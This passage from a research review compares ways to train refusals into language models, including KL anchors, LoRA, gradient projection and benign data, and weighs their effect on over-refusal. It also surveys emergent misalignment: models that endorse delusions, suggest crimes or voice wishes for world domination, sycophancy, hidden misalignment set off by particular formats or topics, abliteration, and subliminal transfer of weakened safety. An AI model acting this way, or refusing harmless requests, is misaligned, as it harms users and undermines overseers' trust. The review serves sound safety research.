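The anchor preserved 4 to 8 points of SQL accuracy and hardly affected safety. Most of the SQL skill remained without the anchor, which is encouraging for using distributions as refusal targets. But Guo and colleagues did not pair fixed refusals with the same task teacher or measure over-refusal.

### Limiting the update itself

Other methods restrict how much training can change particular tokens or weights. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) set a separate limit on the change at each token. They wanted to stop later fine-tuning from erasing existing refusals, which is the reverse of the purpose here. They had found that fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the first few tokens of an answer most.

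Their loss multiplies the usual SFT gradient at each token by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the training token, and β sets the strength of the limit. The weight starts at 1 and falls as training makes the token more likely. If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 5% to 20%, the weight is 0.93 with β = 0.1 but only 0.12 with β = 2. In refusal training, a strong limit could therefore keep a rigid target from changing the model indefinitely.

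Anchoring would not necessarily protect other tasks, because it constrains the model's probabilities only on the training text. Guo and colleagues used it as a baseline for repairing the attacked Llama 2 model. When both attack and repair used the chat format, it cut harmful answers from 62.1% to 6.3%, but SQL accuracy fell from 61.1% to 35.8%. With ROPD, harmful answers fell to 2.4% and SQL accuracy was 62.6%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies the constraint only to a small set of "safety tokens", such as the 50 whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base version. This method is also meant to preserve existing refusals.

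*Low-rank* training instead limits how the weights can change. Each matrix that LoRA adds is the product of two thin matrices, and their width is called the *rank*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-1 update has 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. It can shift the layer's output along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input.

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three R1-Distill models on DirectRefusal, the dataset Huang and colleagues used when they found the large losses. Rank-1 LoRA made the models about as safe as training every weight did, and kept their scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the originals. Training every weight of the 14-billion-parameter model produced an update with an effective rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers, far higher than the refusals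 needed. This suggests that much of the safety tax comes from unnecessary changes to the weights, at least in reasoning models.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse when this works in a linear model that learns a new task after an old one. If the rank is Δ higher than the new task needs, the loss on the old task is at most about C × Δ/D, where C is the loss from always predicting zero and D measures how many directions the old task uses. When Δ is 3, the bound is 2.5% of C for D = 118.5 and 19% for D = 15.5. For D = 1.2, the bound exceeds C, so it gives no useful limit.

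They argue that reasoning uses many directions and simple instruction-following uses few. In line with this, LoRA gave no good trade-off on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without long reasoning. But they did not measure D for either ability, so their explanation is only a plausible reading of one further experiment.

The theory also assumes that the two tasks use unrelated directions in the input, which is least true of harmless questions that sound harmful. If one direction is enough to make a model refuse harmful requests, it can also make the model refuse harmless ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not test for over-refusal, but Lee and colleagues used LoRA in the DirectRefusal run that left Qwen3-0.6B refusing most safe XSTest questions. A low rank can evidently protect reasoning without preventing refusals from spreading to harmless questions.

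### Removing the part of the gradient that interferes

*Gradient projection* protects chosen examples more directly. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute the gradient of the ordinary loss on a few hundred general examples and remove the part of each refusal gradient that lies along it. If a model had two weights, a refusal gradient of (3, 4), and a general gradient pointing along the first weight, the projected gradient would be (0, 4). A small step would leave the loss on the general examples unchanged, while the refusal loss would fall 16/25 as fast as it would without the projection.

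In the earlier one-step formula, a KL anchor counteracts the effect on other prompts after it appears, while projection removes the overlap that causes it. Projection's protection is exact only for very small steps and only for the average loss on the reference examples. It also becomes outdated as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues recomputed the general gradients every 30 steps during SFT. Accuracy on IFEval was 63.0% with these updates, compared with 58.0% when they computed the gradients only once and 57.3% with no projection.

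Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, aim to preserve each layer's outputs on general prompts. They run 1,000 such prompts through the original model and record the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix K. If a weight update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. Real inputs rarely have exactly zero component in any direction, so they allow changes only along directions in which the inputs have very small components.

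Their training is reinforcement learning with no fixed refusals, so it shows how well the constraint works there but not how well it would work with a rigid target. On Qwen2.5-7B, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while GSM8K and AlpacaEval scores stayed within half a point of their starting values. Llama 3 8B lost about 3 points on AlpacaEval. None of the 14 benchmarks includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

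Niu and colleagues also found that an ordinary KL penalty preserved general ability but lost much of the safety gain. This is not strong evidence against KL anchors, because they applied the penalty to the safety training prompts, where it pulls the model back towards its original unsafe answers. An anchor on harmless prompts does not work against the safety training in this way.

The constraint added little training time. On Llama 3 8B, a step took 85 seconds, compared with 81 without it and 108 with the KL penalty. Its effect on safety is a bigger drawback. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of protected prompts from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined, because fewer directions remained for the safety training to use.

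A recent variant applies projection when training on helpful answers instead. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) trains a model on helpful answers to prompts it wrongly refuses, and removes the part of the gradient that lies in a subspace associated with refusal. Its derivation shows that, under a stated condition, this reduces how much such training accidentally strengthens refusal.

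### Anchors compared with extra benign examples

The simplest alternative to these methods is to mix ordinary questions and answers into the training data. Sun and colleagues compared this with projection, using 10,000 fixed refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows their SFT results for Qwen2.5-7B. The StrongREJECT score measures safety under two jailbreak attacks, and AdvGLUE measures language understanding on deliberately altered text. Higher is better in every column.

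| Training | StrongREJECT | IFEval | GPQA | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8 | 64.3 | 34.2 | 73.5 | 77.6 |
| Refusals only | 90.5 | 57.3 | 34.2 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
| Refusals only, with LoRA | 95.5 | 51.4 | 32.8 | 71.5 | 69.8 |
| Refusals and 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 53.4 | 23.6 | 69.9 | 75.4 |
| Refusals with projection | 87.4 | 63.0 | 34.7 | 73.2 | 69.7 |

Projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability and lowered safety by only 3 points. Training with the general examples lowered safety by 20 points and reduced IFEval and GPQA scores more than training on refusals alone did. The general examples clearly helped only on AdvGLUE. Training took 1 hour 49 minutes on refusals alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general examples.

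The general examples came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers by various models, so they added more text from other models to the training data. The model's own answers might have worked better. By the earlier argument about sampled texts, SFT on the reference model's own answers is a noisier form of a forward-KL anchor.

Experiments with self-written answers support this. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on 256 refusal examples mixed with the model's own answers to Alpaca instructions, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, the model already refused most plainly harmful requests, so there was less new refusal behaviour to spread. ThinkSafe, which has no KL term, is a harder test. López-Ávila and colleagues cite a published XSTest refusal rate of 1.2% for it on Qwen3-8B, lower than the 4.4% they reached with their best general anchor, though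 ThinkSafe's harmful prompts were also less concentrated on one topic.

A KL anchor may still work better than SFT on the same harmless examples. When Lee and colleagues replaced SFT on ThinkSafe's harmless answers with a KL anchor, both safety and reasoning improved slightly. Peng and colleagues found that adding more harmless examples helped little once there were as many as harmful ones. They conclude that the detail in the training signal matters more than the amount of data.

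### How far the protection reaches

López-Ávila and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on prompts unlike the anchor prompts. They trained two models with about 5,000 general prompts in the anchor, then repeated the training with 5,000 harmless political prompts added. The table shows results after 12 passes.

| Model | Anchor prompts | Harmful political prompts refused | Harmless political prompts refused | Safe XSTest questions refused | Harmful answers on general safety tests |
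|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | General | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | General and political | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 45.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | General and political | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% | 44.0% |

With only general prompts in the anchor, Qwen3-8B still refused more than half of the harmless political questions. Adding political prompts to the anchor almost eliminated these refusals, but it also lowered refusals of harmful prompts by about 3 points. XSTest refusals did not change, so the protection near the refused topic did not extend to other questions that merely sound dangerous.

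López-Ávila and colleagues addressed those questions with a third set, which contains nearly 12,000 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording. Adding it sharply reduced XSTest refusals. The paper is inconsistent about whether it also increased harmful answers. The main text reports fewer than with refusals alone, but a figure caption reports an increase from near zero.

The anchor also limits spread that a developer might want. Training on political refusals alone had almost eliminated harmful answers on the general safety tests. With the general anchor, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers fell only from 26.3% to 18.5%. The two runs used different versions of the refusal data and different numbers of training passes, but a smaller safety gain with the anchor makes sense, since the same generalisation produces both the extra safety and the over-refusal.

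General capability seems easier to protect, even with reference data unlike the tests. Sun and colleagues replaced their whole reference set with 200 GSM8K arithmetic problems, which resemble neither IFEval nor SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.6% on IFEval and from 0.8% to 3.4% on SimpleQA, about its level before safety training. However, AdvGLUE stayed about 8 points below its original level with every reference set they tested it with.

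Similarity of subject did not reliably predict which reference set would work. Examples of general helpfulness raised IFEval accuracy only to 58.0%, compared with 62.9% for examples of factual correctness. Developers would therefore have to test the protection on each ability they care about. Niu and colleagues found that a mixture of common-sense, mathematics and programming prompts preserved general ability better than any one of them, so a varied set is a reasonable default.

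### Anchored refusals and distribution targets

A rigid target with a good anchor appears to preserve behaviour far from the refused topic about as well as a distillation-style target does. In the closest comparison, Lee and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-0.6B, training on stored refusals with a KL anchor roughly matched on-policy self-distillation on both reasoning and safety, and took about a tenth of the time. The runs used one small model and refusals in its own words, so the result may not extend to a stock refusal sentence.

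An anchor on harmless prompts helps much less with the refusals themselves. In Akhondzadeh and colleagues' experiments, SFT narrowed the model's range of refusals even with a loss on benign prompts, while a distribution target did not. Even with an anchor, developers have a reason to prefer distribution targets if they want varied refusals or want the model to recover when an answer has already started badly.

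Distribution targets also need anchors. Without the loss on benign prompts, Akhondzadeh and colleagues' Llama 3 8B answered almost none of the safe XSTest questions after either kind of training. With that loss, the distribution-trained model answered 44%. The runs differed in other ways, but a gap of this size suggests that, for over-refusal, protecting harmless prompts matters more than the form of the refusal target. (The next section considers whether KL penalties also prevent emergent misalignment.)

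## Does the form of the target affect broad shifts in behaviour?

Most of the evidence on broad shifts comes from models that researchers trained on harmful or flawed answers, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Refusal training teaches nearly the opposite behaviour, so these results may not apply to it. A few studies concern refusals, but in most of them researchers trained models to stop refusing, and none varied only the form of the refusal target.

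### Harmful content and fixed wording

Research on emergent misalignment began in 2025, when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026).

The insecure programs were fixed texts, but that is unlikely to be why training on them caused broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the correct ones did not. Both sets were fixed texts, so the difference came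 from their content.

The effect doesn't require fixed target texts either. Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded inaccurate answers. It had no stored answers to copy, but it too became more misaligned as training went on.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) report similar figures for Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They trained it on answers about code, law, medicine and security, one subject at a time, then asked it general questions. On average, 18.8% of its answers were misaligned after training on harmful answers and 0.4% after training on harmless ones, compared with 0.1% before training. However, training on harmless answers also raised the share of incoherent replies from 1.1% to 6.6%. Harmless fixed texts can evidently do some broad damage, though here it was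 mainly to coherence.

### Training refusals away

*Helpful-only* models comply with every request, however harmful. Developers use them to measure dangerous capabilities, because an ordinary model would refuse to answer many of the test questions. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026) examined several such models and then trained new ones.

Most of the existing models endorsed users' delusions, and most still helped with harmful requests when instructed to refuse in a system prompt. Jinx 32B, a version of Qwen3-32B, suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. A helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 was misaligned much less often, and when it was, it usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions. Jinx and a helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret after giving a harmful answer.

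Little is known publicly about how developers trained these models, so the researchers tried a simple recipe on Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used SFT and reinforcement learning to train the models to comply with harmful requests, and added mathematics problems to preserve ability. The trained models showed many of the same faults, including sycophancy, regret and misalignment that generally grew during training. When the researchers replaced the compliance data in the SFT stage with the same amount of benign data, they saw no egregious misalignment.

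This control again suggests that the content of the training data affects broad shifts in behaviour. The study doesn't compare fixed texts with distributions. Its main recipe also combines stored answers with reinforcement learning, so the study can't show which did more harm.

The text did matter in other ways. In a side experiment that the researchers call cursory, three different models wrote compliant answers to the same prompts, and the models trained on those answers showed different amounts of misalignment. In the discussion under the study, a commenter who had run similar experiments reported that plain, neutral compliance caused much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic compliance. If so, the wording of a fixed text can affect a model's character even when the model complies with the same requests, much as the wording of a refusal affects over-refusal.

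*Abliteration* is a useful comparison because it uses no target text. It edits the weights to remove the internal direction that controls refusal. The study found an abliterated Qwen3.5 model somewhat misaligned and willing to endorse delusions, whereas the commenter found that abliteration left a model's other tendencies mostly intact. Another commenter reported that it made a model more likely to state popular falsehoods, and that the usual KL divergence check did not detect the change. A low average divergence doesn't rule out a change in honesty, because it can hide a large shift on a few questions.

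A model that never learned to refuse may have fewer of these problems. Wang and colleagues tested a helpful-only GPT-4o whose developers had filtered refusals out of the training data. It scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow faults, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but was not broadly misaligned. However, in the helpful-only study, compliance training often produced more misalignment when it started from a base model than from a model with safety training, so removing learned refusals can't be the whole explanation.

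Further training on a description of the model's intended character also reduced most of the faults. The researchers wrote a constitution for a helpful-only assistant and added questions about it to both training stages. Misalignment, regret and disobedience to safety instructions decreased, while the models still complied with harmful requests. Sycophancy remained, and the models also showed less warmth. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, many helpful-only models answered the question without expressing sympathy.

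### Removing refusals on one subject

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, tried to remove refusals on one subject and keep them on others. They use "emergent misalignment" to mean a fall in refusals on those other subjects. Their results are therefore closer to the reverse of over-refusal than to the malicious answers to ordinary questions that Betley and colleagues found.

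They compared two ways of removing refusals. One was SFT on compliant answers written by another model. The other was NPO, described earlier, which lowers the probability of unwanted text (here, the model's own refusals) without supplying a replacement. The table shows the results for refusals of requests in the "safety" category.

| Model and training | Safety requests refused | Cybersecurity requests refused | Biased requests refused | MMLU |
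|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, before | 94.0% | 67.0% | 96.5% | 59.1% |
| SFT on compliant answers | 25.8% | 17.0% | 45.0% | 56.9% |
| NPO on refusals | 36.6% | 10.0% | 39.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before | 98.0% | 93.0% | 100% | 71.7% |
| SFT on compliant answers | 13.2% | 5.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| NPO on refusals | 18.3% | 13.0% | 62.0% | 71.5% |

SFT and NPO both spread compliance widely. NPO spread it somewhat more than SFT on Mistral and less on Qwen, so neither was consistently safer. SFT lowered Qwen's MMLU score by six points, while NPO barely lowered it. Fixed targets may not explain this difference, because NPO also trains on fixed texts. The drop could just as well come from training Qwen on another model's words, since SmolLM wrote the compliant answers for SFT.

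The spread of compliance depended more on the choice of subject than on the choice of method. Removing refusals about cybersecurity left at least 90% of refusals of biased requests in place on both models. Mushtaq and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of the subjects before training. In Mistral, the safety category resembled all the others, whereas cybersecurity mainly resembled safety. This pattern matches where compliance spread, as the similarity kernel would predict.

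Mushtaq and colleagues then added stored refusals on the other subjects, together with benign examples, to protect those refusals. On Mistral, this restored refusals of biased requests to 96.0% with SFT but only to 56.5% with NPO. The SFT model also refused 99% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 67% originally. A fixed refusal can thus spread beyond the behaviour it is meant to preserve, though they did not test whether matching the original distribution would have avoided this.

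### Safety answers and stated values

*Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas* (Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of what safety training does to a model's values. The researchers started with a version of Mistral 7B that had learned to follow instructions but had not learned to refuse. It gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful test requests.

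The researchers wrote four constitutions, based on consequentialism, deontology, virtue ethics and subordination to humanity. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and revise harmful answers, often turning them into refusals. They then trained Mistral on 500 revised safety answers and 500 helpfulness examples. In the narrow runs, all 500 safety answers concerned either harassment or illegal acts.

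Even the narrow training made the model safer in general. The least successful narrow version had a harmful answer rate about 56 percentage points lower than the starting model's. Safety also improved on subjects the researchers had filtered out of the training data, such as misinformation. They call this *emergent alignment*.

The training also changed the models' stated moral views. The researchers asked whether each model would endorse 360 statements, such as one about always following moral rules even when breaking them would do less harm. Training on consequentialist safety answers made the model more utilitarian and less inclined to endorse duties, and training on deontological answers did the reverse. The narrow versions shifted in broadly the same directions. The virtue ethics results were less informative because the starting model already agreed with most of those statements, and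 the subordinate model's replies were so hedged that its views were hard to score.

This is direct evidence that safety training can shift a model's stated values on questions it was never trained on. It doesn't show that rigid targets in particular are responsible, because every version learned from fixed texts. The starting prompts were the same for all four constitutions, so the opposite shifts must have come from the content of the answers. The output distribution of a teacher prompted with one of these constitutions would presumably reflect the same views.

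A model's refusal rate is a poor guide to such changes. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) used an internal feature during SFT to raise or lower a model's sycophancy. In one case sycophancy fell by 53.5% while direct refusals rose by only 1.7%. Raising sycophancy did not consistently weaken refusals either. In the helpful-only study, by contrast, sycophancy accompanied the loss of refusals. Sycophancy and refusals can evidently change together or separately, so developers need to measure sycophancy directly to find out whether refusal training has increased it.

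### A KL penalty or more good examples

In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to keep bad behaviour from spreading. They trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, aiming for it to give such advice only on medical questions. They had about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers to protect its behaviour on other questions.

The simplest method mixed these examples into the training data. Another applied a KL penalty to the same examples, as in the anchors described earlier. The rest included DPO, gradient projection, and a penalty on changes to the model's internal representations.

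Mixing in good examples made the model slightly less aligned on general questions than training on the medical advice alone. Giving the good examples more weight improved general alignment, but the model learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between the two, and training longer with the KL penalty improved its trade-off further.

A commenter on the work asked why the gap was so large. The commenter argued that if the original model had written the good answers, a KL penalty should have little more effect than adding a larger proportion of those answers to the mixture. This argument is another form of the equivalence between sampled texts and distributions. The researchers replied that the original model had not written the answers, so mixing them in taught the model the patterns of that particular dataset, while the KL penalty kept it close to its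 own earlier behaviour.

Suppose a good answer opens with "Absolutely", which the original model would write 5% of the time. Under SFT, the loss on that token is −ln 0.05, or 3.0, so training starts to change the model immediately, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A KL penalty on the same answer starts at zero, because it compares the two models' probabilities for the first word and uses "Absolutely" only as the prefix for the next comparison.

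The researchers also said that some of the good answers were not very aligned on their own. The answers came from a dataset of paired preferences, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than its partner. Training a model to copy a flawed answer teaches it the flaws, whereas a KL penalty does not. Mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better. The comparison therefore shows that matching the original model had an advantage over imitating some rather poor outside text. Repeating the comparison with answers from the original model, as the researchers suggested, would be more informative.

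Even then, the two methods might not give the same result, because a few hundred stored answers are easy to memorise.

### Which examples protect which behaviour

In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using data that contained nothing harmful. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. These answers were always correct. The model got better at mathematics, but it also became more likely to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine.

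This is closer to refusal training in one respect, since every target was correct and harmless. The problem was what the examples had in common. A refusal dataset can have the same flaw if every prompt is harmful and every answer is a refusal, because it contains no examples of prompts the model should answer.

To limit the sycophancy, the researchers used examples in which the assistant corrected users' mistakes about capital cities. The KL penalty and the penalty on internal representations both looked promising, and gradient projection gave the best balance. This ranking is uncertain because results varied a lot between the six training runs. Only corrections about divisors prevented sycophancy on questions about divisors.

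They found a similar pattern in a toy task where a model had to give a colour for each combination of a trigger word and a point. When they reversed the colours for positive-emotion words, the model's accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding a single random string to the training data restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. Negative-emotion words, the category closest to the altered one, were the hardest to protect. Harmless questions that sound dangerous are probably hard to protect from refusal training for the same reason.

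### When the penalty prevents learning

Kaczér and colleagues also compared a KL penalty with added examples, but they computed the penalty on the harmful training data. Unlike an anchor on benign prompts, this penalty directly opposes the behaviour that the developer is trying to teach.

The alternative was to add benign examples from an existing dataset, equal to 5% of the training data. They tried four versions:

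- examples chosen at random
- randomly chosen prompts with new answers written by the original model
- the examples that best separated aligned models from misaligned ones, judged by how much less likely the misaligned models found them
- the same selection with refusals removed

The next table averages results over the four harmful datasets. "Narrow task learned" is the share of misaligned answers on the subject of the training data. A higher share is better in this column, because it means the method didn't stop the model from learning what it was trained on.

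| Protection | Misaligned general answers, 7B | Incoherent general answers, 7B | Narrow task learned, 7B | Misaligned general answers, 32B | Incoherent general answers, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 7.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Random examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| The model's own answers | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% | 5.1% | 1.8% |
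| Selected examples | 2.3% | 17.0% | 36.4% | 11.3% | 10.5% |
| Selected examples without refusals | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 7.7% |

The KL penalty suppressed misalignment and kept the models coherent, but the 7B model learned only about half as much of the narrow task. Kaczér and colleagues judge the selected examples without refusals best overall, which is reasonable for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and wants the models to learn the customers' tasks. But on the larger model, the KL penalty left less misalignment than those examples did. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset.

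As the row for the model's own answers shows, replacing other models' benign answers with the model's own made little difference to misalignment but reduced incoherence in both models tested, from 7.4% to 1.8% in the larger one. Even randomly chosen examples by other models prevented most of the misalignment, in contrast to Azarbal and colleagues' result, so mixing does not always fail. The two groups used different models and different kinds and amounts of benign data, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

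Removing refusals from the selected examples is the only step here that involves refusal texts directly. The selection favoured refusals because misaligned models are especially unlikely to produce them. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that this made the models answer general questions incoherently, so they dropped answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. Incoherence fell by 3.6 points on the 7B model and 2.8 points on the 32B model, and misalignment on the 32B model fell from 11.3% to 4.5%. Fixed refusals were less useful than ordinary helpful answers for protecting a model's general behaviour. However, replacing them changed the content of the data as well as its style, so the result does not show whether refusals would work better as distributions.

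The researchers tested whether the methods block harmless learning by swapping the meanings of arithmetic operators, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on three versions of this task. With the KL penalty, the model never got above 1%, but added examples caused no such problem.

The result was different on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy was 44.6% with the KL penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty's effect also depends on its weight. In reinforcement learning on school arithmetic, a weight of 0.1 lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, but a weight of 1 lowered it to 61.3%, below the untrained model's 66.3%.

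Niu and colleagues found that applying the penalty to the safety prompts removed much of the safety gain. For refusals, the operator result is another reason to apply it to harmless prompts instead.

### Shifts that return or stay hidden

A KL penalty also acts only while it is part of training. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, which found that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but the misalignment spreads again after a little training without it. The explanation is that broad misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than narrow misalignment and is a more stable solution. The penalty keeps the model at the narrow solution, and further training without it moves the model towards the broad one.

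The same could be true of refusals. If refusing anything that sounds dangerous takes a smaller change than refusing only what *is* dangerous, over-refusal might return when a developer drops the anchor and continues training on refusals. The experiments described earlier don't test this, because they kept the anchor until the end of training.

Another weakness of added benign data is that it can hide a shift instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary chat. With up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, which resembles the training data, 22.3% were misaligned with just 20% insecure code in the mixture. Training on 10,000 benign examples after the insecure code did not remove the effect either.

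In another test, they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. GPT-4o behaved normally on standard questions but sometimes gave harmful answers when the same questions mentioned fishing or the sea. Refusal training might likewise produce a model that behaves normally on ordinary prompts but turns evasive or moralising when a prompt resembles the refused ones. XSTest would detect some of this change, but standard tests of tone and honesty would probably not.

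Dubiński and colleagues also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt presents the bad behaviour as acceptable. This left less hidden misalignment when the model had written the training answers itself, though some remained. All of these runs used SFT on fixed texts, so they are evidence about the effect of who wrote the targets, not the effect of using distributions as targets.

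### What applies to refusal training

The difference between a KL penalty and added examples should also apply to refusals, because it comes from the two losses, not from the content of the harmful data. The earlier experiments with anchored refusals are consistent with this. Choosing examples close to the behaviour at risk also mattered in separate experiments on refusals.

The *amount* of misalignment does not carry over to refusal training. Wang and colleagues found that an internal feature they call a toxic persona was active in every misaligned model they examined, and that weakening it reduced the misalignment. Harmful training answers push the model toward such a character, but refusals do not. Refusal training would more plausibly strengthen a cautious or preachy character. The values that Del Pinal and colleagues' models picked up from their safety answers suggest that something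 like this can happen. Whether a fixed refusal strengthens such a character more than a distribution over refusals is an open question.

Some experiments measure broad misalignment after training on distributions, but they don't compare fixed refusals with distributions over refusals. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found that training on a misaligned teacher's probabilities generally transfers more misalignment than training on its text, although the text also transfers a good deal. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that even a safe model can lose its refusals when it repeatedly acts as its own teacher. So matching a distribution doesn't by itself prevent broad shifts in behaviour.

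## When do distillation-style targets do more harm?

If a teacher model has a flaw, training on its distribution can pass on the flaw along with the refusal. The distribution is much harder to check than a stored refusal, which a developer can read and then correct or delete before training, because it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary at every position in an answer.

The teacher in the first worked example sometimes opened with "Sure". A safety filter can discard sampled answers that comply, but a student trained to match the teacher's full distribution also learns to open with "Sure" some of the time.

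### Safety weaknesses passed on through harmless answers

A flawed teacher can weaken a student's safety even when every training prompt is harmless. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of the weakness gets through. They used Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5-7B as teachers, and trained students from the same model families:

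1. Find the teacher's refusal direction from 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts.
2. Subtract a multiple of this direction while the teacher answers 1,000 harmless prompts. Larger multiples weaken refusal more.
3. Discard broken or repetitive answers, and keep only prompts with usable answers both with and without the change.
4. Train one student on the unchanged teacher's answers and a separate student on the answers from each strength.

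The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench.

| Strength of the change | Llama teacher | Llama student | Qwen teacher | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

At the greatest strength, the Qwen teacher's rate rose by 88 points and the student's by 54, so 61% of the weakness transferred. For Llama, 32% transferred, and almost none did until the teacher was badly compromised.

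These students trained on the teacher's written answers rather than its probabilities, so fixed texts can also pass on a safety weakness, and a filter for harmful content would remove little. The experiment had no control that disturbed the teacher in a random direction, so part of the effect could come from disturbance in general. The weakened teacher may also have written visibly different answers, such as ones with fewer warnings. If so, some of the transfer would be ordinary imitation.

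### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any explicit reference to the animal. Students trained on the numbers came to prefer the same animal. The effect did not appear between models that started from different random weights.

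A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared start helps. Suppose the teacher began as a copy of the student and then moved a small distance u in weight space. On any prompt, their outputs differ by about Ju, where J contains the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJu. The part of that step along u is proportional to uᵀJᵀJu, or |Ju|², which cannot be negative. Matching the teacher on any subject, even number sequences, therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights along u. A particular trait may still fail to transfer, because the step can also move the student in other directions. If the student started from different weights, its gradients would differ from the teacher's and the argument would no longer apply.

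Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a shared start is not strictly necessary, although it makes a large difference with sampled text. They trained versions of Pythia-160M, a small base model, on numbers from teachers with an animal preference, and trained control students on numbers from teachers without one.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among those students |
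|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pre-training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The shared start mattered much less when the teacher supplied a full distribution at every token. In these runs, the student wrote continuations of ordinary documents, and a filter removed texts that mentioned the animal. Every student in the main comparison still became more likely than its control to name the animal, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. The preference also transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, some from different families.

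Tang and colleagues conclude that full distributions transfer preferences more consistently and with less training. Most of their distribution teachers had learned the preference differently from the number-writing teachers, so the form of the target may not explain the whole difference.

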